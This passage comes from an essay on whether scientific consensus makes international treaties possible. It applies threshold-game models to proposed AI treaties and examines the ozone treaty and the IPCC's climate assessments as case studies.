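Young's argument is compatible with Barrett's, because Barrett's model treats all countries as identical and so leaves out uncertainty about which of them would win or lose. Together they imply that a treaty is easiest to reach when governments know where the danger lies but not which of them would have to give up the most to avoid it. Expert research can reveal both. An assessment that located the threshold would help a treaty, but one that showed a powerful state how much it stood to lose could prevent agreement.

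The veil of uncertainty also helps more with getting states to sign an agreement than with getting them to comply. A state that later discovers it loses from the agreement has a reason to leave or cheat. The idea is also hard to test, because outsiders seldom know what governments privately expected when they signed.

### Which kind of uncertainty does AI present?

AI involves several kinds of uncertainty at once. Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, which in Barrett's model is a disagreement about *X*, the expected loss from crossing the threshold. Suppose crossing it would cost each country 300, but experts put the chance of this loss at one in ten. The expected loss is then 30, and the worked example applies unchanged. A dispute about the odds need not prevent a treaty, as long as even the lower estimates put the expected loss above the cost of restraint. At one in a hundred,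 the expected loss is 3 and restraint costs 15, so no country would choose restraint even if it knew the threshold exactly.

The probability of catastrophe beyond the threshold also affects how uncertain the threshold's location can be before a treaty fails. If the probability is one in ten, the range of possible thresholds can be 30 units wide, and if catastrophe is certain, it can be 300. People who fear human extinction might therefore object that the loss would be large enough to make any realistic uncertainty about the threshold irrelevant. Barrett discusses a related argument by the economist Martin Weitzman, in which potential losses have no upper limit. On that assumption, every country should restrain itself without waiting for a treaty. But the assumption also implies that people would give up anything to reduce the risk slightly, and as Kenneth Arrow observed, people don't do that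 even to protect their own lives.

The threshold for dangerous AI looks much more uncertain than the thresholds in the laboratory games. In the 2014 experiment, every group failed when the top of the possible range was only 14 per cent above the bottom. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would set limits on training computation that differ by a factor of ten thousand. That gap overstates the purely scientific uncertainty, because some drafters are more cautious than others and computation is only a rough proxy for danger, but nobody claims to know the dangerous level to within 14 per cent.

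The absence of a treaty therefore doesn't necessarily mean that experts disagree. Suppose every AI researcher agreed that a dangerous level of capability exists, and also that it could lie anywhere within a very wide range. In Barrett's model, governments would still free-ride despite this scientific consensus. A treaty may therefore depend more on narrowing that range than on getting experts to agree.

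Barrett assumes that all countries hold the same beliefs about the threshold, so the model leaves out one way in which disagreement could do extra damage. When experts are divided, countries can hold different beliefs. In the worked example, a government that trusts an adviser who puts the threshold at 100 will see that the other nine countries already supply 135, and will stop contributing. If the true threshold is 150, its withdrawal causes the catastrophe. Agreement among experts would help here if they agreed on the right number.

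If scientists can't say precisely where a dangerous threshold lies, governments could agree on a red line themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg suspect that climate negotiators wanted science to set their temperature limit because a limit chosen by politicians would not be credible. A state that slightly exceeds a negotiated limit on AI computation suffers no sudden harm, so the treaty would need its own penalties. Barrett's example is the ozone treaty, which restricted trade with countries that didn't join. Some red lines avoid part of this difficulty because they don't require anyone to estimate a threshold, such as a ban on giving AI systems authority to launch nuclear weapons.

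### Where the model fits AI badly

Barrett's model has many similar countries, whereas the most advanced AI systems come from a few. He found that, with the costs he assumes, a treaty among three or fewer countries can achieve full cooperation even without the threat of a catastrophe. The worked example shows how having fewer countries could help. If two countries shared the whole loss of 300 equally, a unit of effort would be worth 1.5 to each of them even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, so both would contribute. But an AI catastrophe would also hurt the many countries that don't build such systems. If each of the two leading states bore only a fifth of the loss, a unit would be worth 0.6 to it, and both would free-ride again.

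The model also assumes that effort adds up, so one country can make up for another. This is true of cutting emissions but may not be true of restraint in building a dangerous AI system, because if one country goes ahead, restraint by nine others can't make up for it. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, and Carlsson and colleagues tested it too. When every member of a group had to reach the threshold individually, groups did very well if the threshold was known and almost always failed if it was uncertain. Their experiment therefore casts doubt on Barrett's result for emissions but supports it for weakest-link problems, which AI may be. The comparison holds best for loss of control, where one careless developer could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Against misuse, other countries can partly compensate with better defences, such as faster vaccine production.

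The model omits a second disadvantage of holding back. A country that skips its share of emission cuts saves money, but a country that keeps building AI while its rivals pause may also gain a military or commercial lead, so the temptation to defect can grow as others comply. Barrett also assumes that countries obey the treaties they join, and is concerned mainly with whether they join. That assumption is optimistic where inspectors can't easily check what a laboratory is doing.

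The veil of uncertainty is also uneven. Governments with leading AI companies can already see that a limit on the most advanced systems would hurt them more than it would hurt others. They know much less about who would suffer in a catastrophe, since an engineered pandemic could start in any country and spread to the others. Young's argument therefore gives some support to negotiating early, before more states learn what they would lose from such a limit.

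Finally, the threshold for AI may move. As developers find more efficient methods, the same amount of computation produces a more capable system, so a limit that was safe when governments signed could be too high a few years later. Better defences could raise the threshold instead. In the experiments, new information narrowed the range of possible thresholds but left the average unchanged. Hurlstone and colleagues note that nobody has tested what happens when a threshold turns out to be closer than people had thought. They suggest that this could either spur a group to act or make it give up.

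## What did scientists agree on when the ozone treaty was signed?

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), synthetic gases that were used in spray cans, refrigerators, insulating foam and the cleaning of electronics. Many commentators treat it as the model of a treaty that followed from scientific agreement. Benedick (2005), the chief US negotiator, partly supports them. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, his testimony to the US Senate, he said that international scientific consensus had been "essential", but also that the arguments for controls had "rested on unproven scientific theories". Both statements can be true, because by 1987 scientists agreed on some claims about ozone and not on others.

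### Ten years of changing forecasts

The ozone layer, high in the stratosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that can damage DNA and cause cancer. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, at the University of Michigan, proposed that chlorine could destroy ozone there in a chain reaction, but they knew of very little chlorine at that height. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, identified a source. CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift upwards until ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine, which reacts in two steps:

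- Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>
- ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>

A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule in the first step and is released in the second, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

Molina and Rowland predicted an ozone loss of 7 to 13 per cent over the next hundred years, according to *The Hole Story*, a sceptical 1992 article in Reason magazine. The US National Academy of Sciences then revised the forecast four times in eight years. The Academy's first two figures are in Jacobs's *New assessments of ozone depletion* (1980), and the next two are in The Christian Science Monitor's *Ozone less endangered*.

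| Year | Who made the forecast | Predicted loss of ozone |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland | 7 to 13% |
| 1976 | National Academy of Sciences | 7.5% |
| 1979 | National Academy of Sciences | 16.5% |
| 1982 | National Academy of Sciences | 5 to 9% |
| 1984 | National Academy of Sciences | 2 to 4% |

Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues (1986), in *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, traced these swings largely to chemistry rather than to changing assumptions about future emissions. Laboratories had measured reaction rates more accurately, and modellers had added reactions they had overlooked. Official bodies in different countries also disagreed. A British government report from the time of the 16.5 per cent forecast expressed doubt that such estimates meant much, and the atmospheric scientist Guy Brasseur found that official reports had in some cases "sharply differed".

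The first national limits on CFCs came before scientists had settled the size of the problem. In September 1976 the Academy endorsed the Molina–Rowland hypothesis but advised the government to postpone regulation. A month later two US agencies nevertheless proposed phasing out CFCs in aerosols, and the ban took effect in 1978, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*, published in Resources at the time, described most European countries and Japan as more cautious.

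### The Vienna Convention

International talks began in Stockholm in January 1982 with about twenty countries. In March 1985, 21 nations adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It was a framework convention, which sets out general duties and a procedure for agreeing on specific limits later, in separate treaties called protocols. States promised to cooperate on research, share information and base any future measures on relevant scientific considerations, but they did not commit to any cuts in CFCs.

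Governments had tried to agree on limits and failed. The United States and its allies wanted other countries to copy the American aerosol ban. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which its companies could meet without reducing their output. Each side was proposing roughly what it had already done, so more accurate forecasts would not necessarily have ended the dispute.

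The convention's timing suggests that treaties don't always follow scientific alarm. Governments adopted it when the Academy's forecast of ozone loss was at its lowest yet, and two months before the paper that first drew wide attention to a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1985 a senior British official, Daniel Gruffydd Jones, told a meeting of the UN Environment Programme that nobody still questioned whether to control CFCs, only how, according to the programme's minutes. Yet Benedick describes the British government of that year as strongly opposed to meaningful controls, so a government could evidently accept the need for some control without committing itself to much.

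### The hole and the assessment

On 16 May 1985 (BAS Club, *Marking 40 years since the discovery of the ozone hole*, 2025), three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey published measurements that no model had predicted. Ozone above their station at Halley Bay was about 40 per cent lower each spring than in the 1960s, and recovered later in the season. In *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) pointed out that people had by default accepted the usual forecasts as global estimates, though the models behind them covered a single latitude, 30° north. Air circulation over Antarctica had apparently not changed, so they argued that scientists had to consider chemical causes.

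Scientists soon accepted that the ozone hole was real, but they disputed its cause. Benedick recalled that computers had discarded the satellite readings as errors because they were so far below what the models allowed. But RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, reports that NASA's satellite team had concluded by December 1984 that its low readings were genuine, and had submitted them to a conference.

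By then scientists were well into the largest review of the subject so far, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*. NASA coordinated it, and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), UNEP, the European Commission, a German ministry and two other US agencies co-sponsored it. According to its *Introduction and Science Summary* (1986), about 150 scientists from 11 countries took part. They drafted chapters in more than 30 small meetings, and reviewers then criticised the drafts at a week-long workshop in Switzerland.

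For the chapter on forecasts, Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues asked several groups of modellers, including one from DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, to run the same scenarios with the same reaction rates. If companies went on releasing the two main CFCs at the 1980 rate, models that treated the atmosphere as a single column predicted an eventual ozone loss of 5 to 8 per cent. Models that also represented latitude predicted a global average loss of about 9 per cent, with 4 per cent in the tropics and 14 per cent near the poles. Every model, including DuPont's, predicted a loss from CFCs alone. All of them also predicted a severe loss at an altitude of 40 kilometres, where, in theory, chlorine would do the most damage.

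Other gases that affect ozone were also accumulating in the atmosphere. Carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone, and methane also increases total ozone. When modellers assumed twice as much of both gases, somewhat more nitrous oxide, and CFC releases a fifth below the rate at the time, single-column models gave results ranging from a 3.5 per cent loss of total ozone to a 0.1 per cent gain. So although scientists agreed that CFCs destroy ozone, they could not be sure whether total ozone would fall or rise.

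Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues were frank about the uncertainty in forecasts of ozone loss. In one test, scientists ran a model 329 times, varying each reaction rate at random within its margin of error. With CFCs released at the rate of the time, the average loss was about 6 per cent, but results within one standard deviation ranged from almost nothing to about 11 per cent. Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues thought the uncertainty might be as small as a factor of four if the models left out nothing important. They warned readers not to be surprised if a 1985 estimate of 7 per cent changed to 4 or 12 per cent by 1988.

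Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, argues that ozone science "actually became more uncertain" as researchers understood more of its complexity. The assessment gives his claim some support. In 1979 the Academy had calculated, with about 95 per cent confidence, that errors in twenty reaction rates could change the forecast by a factor of 1.72. The 1985 figure was higher, at 1.84, even though it covered only nine reactions and had just 68 per cent confidence. It was higher because the earlier study had ignored the effect of temperature on the errors. However, forecasts had changed less since 1981 than in the six years before, and scientists had begun to narrow the range by rejecting model runs that did not match the real atmosphere.

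The assessment contained almost nothing about the ozone hole. In one model, ozone over the pole fell by 2 to 3 per cent, far less than Farman and colleagues had measured. Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues judged it "premature" to do more than note the finding and recommend close attention to it.

### What negotiators knew in 1987

Formal negotiations on limits opened in December 1986. Delegates received a short summary of the science, UNEP's *Executive Summary of the Assessment of Ozone Layer Modification* (1986). According to it, statistical analysis had found no significant trend in total ozone worldwide, and nobody had established the cause of the Antarctic loss or knew what it meant for the rest of the planet.

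The summary's forecasts depended heavily on how fast CFC production would grow. If emissions grew by less than 1.5 per cent a year, ozone would fall by less than 3 per cent over 70 years. At 3 per cent growth, the loss would reach 10 per cent and then accelerate. Either forecast was defensible, because production of the two main CFCs had risen by more than 7 per cent in 1984 but had only returned to about its 1977 level. Part of the uncertainty therefore came from future demand for refrigerators and foam, which atmospheric chemists could not resolve. The summary also contained a strong argument against delay, which was that ozone would take tens to hundreds of years to recover once it had changed.

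The possible harm was easier to explain to the public. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that a 5 per cent loss of ozone would let in about 10 per cent more ultraviolet light, and the Academy had estimated 12,000 to 30,000 extra cases of skin cancer for every 1 per cent of ozone lost. At that rate, even a 2 per cent loss would mean 24,000 to 60,000 extra cases.

In April 1987, between negotiating sessions, modellers met in Würzburg, West Germany, to compare their models' predictions under different proposed controls. UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments of Ozone Layer* (1987) records that all the models gave similar ozone losses for a given strategy, within the limits of what they could simulate. This may have been the most useful agreement of all, because it let delegates compare a freeze with a deep cut even if every model was wrong about the real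 atmosphere in the same way.

More than 20 countries signed the protocol in Montreal that September. An expedition was still in Antarctica, using aircraft, balloons and satellites to find out why the hole formed. It announced its first results about two weeks after the signing. In March 1988, six months after the signing, the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of more than 100 scientists, published a new analysis of nearly all the ozone measurements. The table shows what had changed.

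| Claim | September 1987 | March 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs release chlorine that destroys ozone in the stratosphere | Agreed | Agreed |
| Continued growth in CFCs could cause serious losses | Agreed as a possibility, with widely varying estimates | Agreed, with signs that the models were too optimistic |
| Ozone has already declined outside Antarctica | No significant trend established | Yes, by 1.7 to 3.0% between 30° and 64° north since 1969 |
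| CFCs caused that decline | No established decline to explain | Perhaps "wholly, or in part" |
| CFCs cause the Antarctic hole | Unknown | Strong evidence that man-made chlorine is mainly responsible |

Besides confirming earlier fears, the panel rejected published claims, based on satellite data, that the world was losing about 1 per cent of its ozone each year. The satellite instruments had deteriorated, and researchers had corrected for this wrongly. The panel also found that winter ozone losses in the north were larger than the models had predicted.

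Benedick later said that the panel had implicated CFCs "beyond dispute". This is accurate enough for Antarctica but too strong for the rest of the world, where part of the measured decline might have come from other causes. In *Ozone and climate governance*, the sociologist Reiner Grundmann (2018) understates the agreement. He says the panel agreed that ozone had declined but not on why, which fits the global findings but omits its conclusion about the Antarctic hole.

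### A treaty designed to change

The original protocol required industrialised countries to freeze their use of five CFCs, then halve it by the end of the 1990s, and to freeze their use of three related compounds called halons. The 50 per cent cut in CFCs was a compromise between governments that wanted nearly complete elimination and governments that wanted a freeze. It would have made little sense if scientists had been certain that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Benedick notes that later studies showed the Antarctic loss would be permanent if chlorine stayed at its existing level.

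Governments could accept a compromise more easily because they expected to revise it. Article 6 of the treaty, quoted in a UNEP document for the parties, requires them to assess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must appoint panels of experts at least a year before each assessment. They can then tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a vote that binds every member without further ratification. Adding new chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

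The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, and by July four panels had reported on the science, environmental effects, technology and economics for its first review. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) combined their findings and set out options ranging from the existing limits to a complete phase-out of CFCs. According to UNEP's *Final Report*, the panel chairs took questions from governments at a meeting in Nairobi, and Robert Watson of NASA explained how each option would affect chlorine levels and ozone. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, according to a WMO chronology. They also added other chemicals and created a fund to help poorer countries comply. The list of controlled substances eventually grew from eight to more than 90.

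IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), a review by an environmental policy institute, calls this approach "start and strengthen". It changes what experts have to agree on before governments can act. To sign the first version, governments had to believe that some reduction was sensible, and a state that thought the danger was exaggerated could hope to be proved right at the first review. Governments committed to a phase-out only after scientists had linked chlorine to the ozone hole and found ozone losses over populated areas.

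This order of events fits the claim that agreement among experts leads to stricter rules. In March 1989 the European Community, which had led the opposition two years earlier, decided to eliminate CFCs by the end of the century. But by then replacements for CFCs had also improved, and companies knew from the treaty that the market was going to shrink. The dates alone can't show how much of the tightening was due to the science.

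### Competing explanations

The best-known explanation is by Peter Haas, whose general theory holds that networks of like-minded experts can influence what governments want. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), based on more than 35 interviews and files from UNEP and the US State Department, Haas argued that atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials formed such a network. They gathered evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, persuaded individuals and in some cases gained control of decision-making channels. He considered their influence on the US government and DuPont their most important success, because it changed the situation every other government and company faced.

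In this version, experts need to persuade only one powerful government and one dominant company, whose decisions then put pressure on other countries and companies. The weak point is who counts as a member of the network. A chart based on Haas's work, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists Molina, Rowland, Watson and Farman, but also Benedick, the chief US negotiator, and his superior at the State Department, John Negroponte. If Benedick was a member, then the network influenced the US negotiating position partly by definition. The stronger evidence is that it also influenced people outside it, such as DuPont's managers.

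In *Ozone Discourse*, the political scientist Karen Litfin doubts that the evidence could have persuaded anyone by itself. She agrees that a small group without conventional political or economic power helped bring most governments to accept the treaty, but argues that its influence came from how its members framed uncertain knowledge. These "knowledge brokers", who translated research for policymakers, could present the same forecast as a reason to wait for proof or as a reason to act before the damage became irreversible. The ozone hole matters most to her argument because it made the case for acting early much more convincing, even though scientists could not explain it and had not agreed how to account for it in their forecasts. Grundmann similarly thinks that the image of a "hole" gave the problem an urgency that gradual thinning had lacked.

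Litfin's account explains better than Haas's why an unexplained observation could help a treaty, but it is harder to test because almost any outcome is compatible with the claim that framing mattered. One test would be whether delegates who saw the same summary drew different conclusions depending on who had briefed them. The split between the United States and Europe is consistent with this, but the two sides also had different commercial interests.

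Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives more weight to organised assessments than to individual experts or their rhetoric. In the 1970s and early 1980s, each side could cite whichever national report suited it. The 1985 assessment made this harder because scientists from the main opposing countries had taken part and their governments' agencies had helped pay for it. It limited the claims a delegation could credibly make, although uncertainty remained. After 1987, Parson argues, the technical panels were just as important. Engineers from the industries that used CFCs told governments which uses they could replace and how soon, so governments could tighten the limits without relying on producers, who warned that this was impossible.

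Benedick emphasises negotiation and political judgement. The European Community opposed strong limits largely based on information from a few companies, and his team once found an official EC instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. Opponents inside the Reagan administration suggested people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Their campaign drew ridicule, and Reagan personally confirmed the US position. In Benedick's account, governments weighed incomplete evidence against the risk of waiting. Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015) also describe the proof as inconclusive at the time in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*, a collection with contributions from other participants. As a diplomat, Benedick had reason to emphasise diplomacy, but the scientific documents from 1986 confirm his account of the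 uncertainty.

Other scholars give business interests a much larger role. Five companies in the United States, Britain, West Germany and France dominated world production of CFCs, so a treaty had to change the behaviour of very few firms. Grundmann argues that the 1978 aerosol ban had put American producers at a disadvantage, and that they wanted international rules to impose similar costs on their European competitors. Robert Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, adds that the problem was suited to a technological solution, which gave unusual influence to the companies able to develop substitutes.

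Pumps and other propellants were available as substitutes in spray cans years before the treaty. Benedick says that the targets for refrigeration and electronics were initially beyond the best technology available, and that many replacements followed because the protocol guaranteed a market for them. Cheap alternatives probably made the first cuts acceptable, and the treaty then brought down the price of later ones.

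A coalition of about 500 US companies that made or used CFCs accepted the idea of international limits in September 1986. The aerosol ban was by then eight years old, so the disadvantage it caused can't explain why the companies changed their position that year. Either the new assessment or the threat of further US regulation could explain it, since the Clean Air Act allowed the government to restrict any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer. European producers had access to the same assessment but kept citing scientific uncertainty. Commercial and legal circumstances therefore explain the difference between the two industries better than the science does, though the science may explain the timing of the American shift.

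A related explanation is that the treaty was a good bargain for the United States. In 1987 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that the value of avoiding deaths from skin cancer far exceeded the cost of controls. This would have appealed to officials who had no interest in environmental diplomacy. This explanation still depends on the science, because the economists needed forecasts of ozone loss to make the calculation. They didn't need an exact figure, because if the benefits are many times the costs, even the low forecasts justify action.

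DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs is hard to attribute to one reason. The company announced it later in the month that the Ozone Trends Panel published its findings. The panel included both Rowland and M. McFarland, apparently the Mack McFarland whom Haas identifies as DuPont's main scientific adviser on CFCs. DuPont's managers may have acted because their own scientist accepted the evidence, because they expected to profit from substitutes, or for both reasons.

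### Did consensus have to come first?

The ozone case supports the premise only if a "shared picture of the risk" does not require agreement on the size or timing of the harm. Before they accepted binding limits, governments had an agreed account of how CFCs destroy ozone and good reason to think the harm could be serious, but no agreed estimate of how large it would be or when it would occur, and no established evidence of worldwide damage. This fits Haas's view that experts influence governments by explaining causes rather than by supplying probabilities. It counts against the claim that governments accept limits only once scientists have settled the likelihood and timing of a danger.

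Even the modest version has not been shown to be necessary. The treaty followed agreement on the mechanism by more than a decade, and for most of that time governments with the same basic theory acted very differently. The assessment and the discovery of the hole came between the failure to agree on limits in 1985 and the success in 1987, but the position of American industry and the determination of US negotiators also changed. No comparable negotiation took place without the assessment, so nobody can say whether one would have failed.

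The case also complicates Scott Barrett's argument that an unknown threshold prevents cooperation. Ozone depletion did have a threshold. According to Benedick, chlorine over Antarctica had tripled with no visible effect, and the seasonal collapse began only when chlorine passed about two parts per billion. Nobody had predicted this, so the governments at Montreal were trying to limit gradual damage that every extra tonne of CFCs would make worse, not to stay below a threshold. Several of them considered the cost low enough to justify acting without knowing where any threshold was.

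## What did the IPCC's consensus do for climate treaties?

Governments set up the IPCC in 1988, a year after the Montreal Protocol and four years before the first climate treaty. Over the next three decades scientists became steadily more certain that people are warming the planet, and the panel recorded each step in its reports. Governments' obligations to cut emissions became stricter for part of that period and then became looser. If agreement among experts leads governments to accept binding limits, those obligations should have kept getting stricter.

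### How the panel works

The panel's members are 195 governments. Scientists write its reports by reviewing published research, and the panel does no research of its own. More than 700 selected authors and thousands of expert reviewers worked on the assessment that ended in 2023, according to Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025) in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*. Three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and mitigation (ways to cut emissions).

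Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC 2013), governments first agree on an outline, a schedule and a budget. Governments and accredited organisations then nominate experts. The elected officers of each working group choose authors mainly from these nominees, and must aim for a range of scientific views and countries. Other experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. Authors must identify opposing views that have significant scientific support, and the panel publishes the reviewers' comments with the authors' replies.

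Governments "accept" the full report without editing its chapters. Acceptance means that they consider the report balanced, though they haven't discussed every line. Delegates examine the short Summary for Policymakers much more closely, because ministers and journalists seldom read anything else. They try to reach consensus on each sentence, in a meeting that usually lasts about five days.

*The Politics of Approval* (Hughes 2024) describes the meetings where governments approve the IPCC's summaries. Authors attend and judge whether each proposed change is consistent with the chapters. This limits what a government can insert, but delegates can still make a sentence vaguer or get it deleted. If the approved summary differs from a chapter, the authors then adjust the chapter to match. The United States, Germany and Britain supplied 34 per cent of the authors who drafted the summaries for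 the last two assessments, so large developing countries often use the meetings to contest how those authors have framed the subject.

The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) also defines standard terms that authors have to use to express how sure they are. "Confidence" runs from very low to very high, and combines the quality of the evidence with how far experts agree. "Likelihood" expresses a probability. A "likely" outcome has at least a 66 per cent chance, a "very likely" one at least 90 per cent, and a "virtually certain" one at least 99 per cent. The two scales keep disagreement among experts separate from the odds of an event, so authors can report with high confidence that something is unlikely. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, they are supposed to describe the evidence and agreement rather than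 give a probability.

### Reports and treaties side by side

In 1990 the IPCC was certain that human emissions were raising greenhouse gas concentrations and would warm the planet further. But it reported that the warming so far could be largely natural, and that scientists were unlikely to detect a clear human effect for a decade or more. Two years later governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. Like the Vienna Convention on ozone, it set no specific limits. Industrialised countries accepted the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels, in wording too loose to enforce. The convention states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible damage, so its drafters evidently expected to act without that certainty.

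In late 1995 the IPCC concluded that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". Governments had already decided in Berlin that April to negotiate numerical limits for industrialised countries, so the finding can't explain why the negotiations began, but it may have helped them succeed. In Geneva in July 1996, the US negotiator Timothy Wirth cited the new assessment when he announced that the United States would support binding targets. This is good evidence that experts influenced a powerful government's change of position, although the Clinton administration was already sympathetic to climate policy.

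The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their combined emissions to at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. Five months earlier, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that exempted developing countries from new limits or would seriously harm the American economy. The United States never ratified the protocol. The Senate objected on grounds of fairness and cost, and further research on the causes of warming could not have resolved those objections.

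| IPCC report | Human influence on the climate | Agreement that followed | Obligation to cut emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Not yet detected | Framework Convention, 1992 | A non-binding aim for industrialised countries |
| 1995 | "Discernible" | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Binding targets for industrialised countries |
| 2001 | "Likely" the cause of most recent warming | No new treaty; Kyoto enters into force in 2005 | Kyoto targets, without the United States |
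| 2007 | "Very likely" the cause | Copenhagen Accord, 2009, which is not a treaty | Voluntary pledges |
| 2013 | "Extremely likely" the cause (at least 95 per cent) | Paris Agreement, 2015 | Each state sets its own target |
| 2021 | "Unequivocal" | No new treaty | No change |

The Kyoto Protocol, the only treaty in the table to require specific emissions cuts, was adopted when the IPCC had gone no further than calling human influence on the climate "discernible". The Paris Agreement's legally binding obligations are mainly procedural. States must submit a target, report on it and replace it every five years, but they choose the target themselves and have no legal duty to meet it.

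The treaties have had modest results. *UN projections say world is losing ground* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that if governments do everything they have promised, the world will be 2.6°C warmer in 2100 than before industrialisation, compared with 2.8°C on its current path. The Paris goal is to stay well below 2°C. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026 and is due to leave the 1992 convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

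Governments gave up imposed targets partly to get nearly every country to join. Kyoto set no targets for China or India, whose emissions then grew rapidly, and a treaty that covered them had to offer terms they would accept. The change therefore doesn't show that scientific certainty weakened commitments. A looser treaty may also reduce emissions more than a strict one if it covers every country instead of a few. But the sequence counts against the expectation that governments will accept stricter obligations as scientists become more certain.

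Scientists and diplomats have also influenced each other, so it is harder to say whether the science or the diplomacy came first. Hughes describes how governments wrote rules on forests into the Kyoto Protocol for political and economic reasons, then asked the panel for a report that supplied a scientific basis for applying them. Similarly, scientists had paid little attention to a 1.5°C limit before the Paris Agreement named it as a goal. The panel then produced a special report on it, and the limit became a standard subject of research.

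### What governments argue about

Haas's theory implies that politics should influence science less as experts become more certain and more united. Hai (2025), in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, tested this with records of the meetings at which governments approve the IPCC's summaries. Hai expected conflict between large polluters and small, vulnerable countries over how serious climate change is, or between older industrial powers and newer ones, such as India and China, over who should bear the cost.

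The records come from the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, an independent reporting service that covers the meetings. Hai digitised its accounts of six meetings, from 2013–14 and 2021–23, and linked them to 574 statements in the draft summaries. For example, when India and Saudi Arabia asked to change a sentence that New Zealand, Britain, Canada and Ireland defended, Hai recorded the first two as opposing the draft and the other four as supporting it. A statistical model then placed 86 countries on a single scale, with those that tended to take the same side close together.

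The United States was near one end of the scale and India near the other, although both are large emitters. Most small countries were in the middle. Hai used countries' voting records in the UN General Assembly to measure their attitudes to the American-led international order. These records explained 48 per cent of the variation in countries' positions, while total emissions explained only 13 per cent. The main dispute was therefore among large polluters, who divided much as they did on other issues.

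Written comments on the draft summaries show what these disputes are about. Hughes quotes China's complaint that a 2014 draft highlighted recent emissions "in a selective manner" and left out emissions per person and the long historical record. Other commenters, in line with the views of developed countries, asked for more on the growth of emissions in Asia. Both sets of figures could be correct, but the governments disagreed about which ones belonged in a document that would influence who had to make cuts.

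Hai then compared every pair of countries on every statement, scoring 100 if they took the same side, −100 if they took opposite sides and 0 if they did not interact. Countries that voted differently at the UN disagreed more often, but this effect was about a third smaller on the statements that the authors had marked as least certain than on those marked as most certain. Hai's explanation is that when the science is uncertain, rival polluters can all support wording that emphasises doubt, but once it is certain, they are left with the question of who should pay.

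This second finding is fragile. Even for the countries furthest apart, the predicted change is about two statements out of 574, and the estimate is imprecise. For comparison, the United States and Saudi Arabia took the same side on 14 statements and opposite sides on 22. Hai also expected uncertainty to increase conflict between large and small emitters, but found no sign that it did. Statements about who emitted what may be unusually certain and unusually contentious, which would produce the same pattern. Hai compares statements within the same section of a report, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

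All six meetings also took place after scientists had settled the main question, so the data can't show how governments behaved before then. Hughes's account of the 1990 negotiations provides a little evidence about that earlier period. The American delegation wanted the text to emphasise uncertainty, while the Soviet Union wanted caveats and a mention of possible benefits to agriculture. Two rival powers with large emissions were pushing in the same direction, as Hai's theory predicts, but this is only one episode.

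Greater certainty therefore seems to change what governments fight over rather than keep politics out of science. During the approval of the 2022 summary on mitigation, China proposed replacing a reference to phasing out fossil fuels with weaker language, and Saudi Arabia and India wanted to delete it. The final text used "phase-out" only once, about facilities with high emissions. At the 2023 climate summit, the United Arab Emirates, which was presiding, claimed that there was "no science" behind demands for a phase-out to keep warming below 1.5°C. It could make this claim partly because other governments had removed the relevant words from the summary.

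Governments have failed six meetings in a row, most recently in October 2026, to agree on when the next IPCC reports should appear, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Many want all three reports in time for the 2028 "global stocktake", the Paris Agreement's formal review of progress. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal of those that want the reports on impacts and mitigation to come out after it. The case for a slower schedule is that the faster one would leave authors less than three years and tie science to a political deadline (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*).

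Under all four timetables that delegates considered in October, the report on physical science would come out in April or May 2028, so the dispute is about the findings on damage and remedies, which bear most directly on what governments should do. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that delegates approved a budget for 2027 in early December but put off the timetable until March. Requiring everyone's consent gives each report authority, but it also lets a few governments delay one.

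### Should the panel seek consensus?

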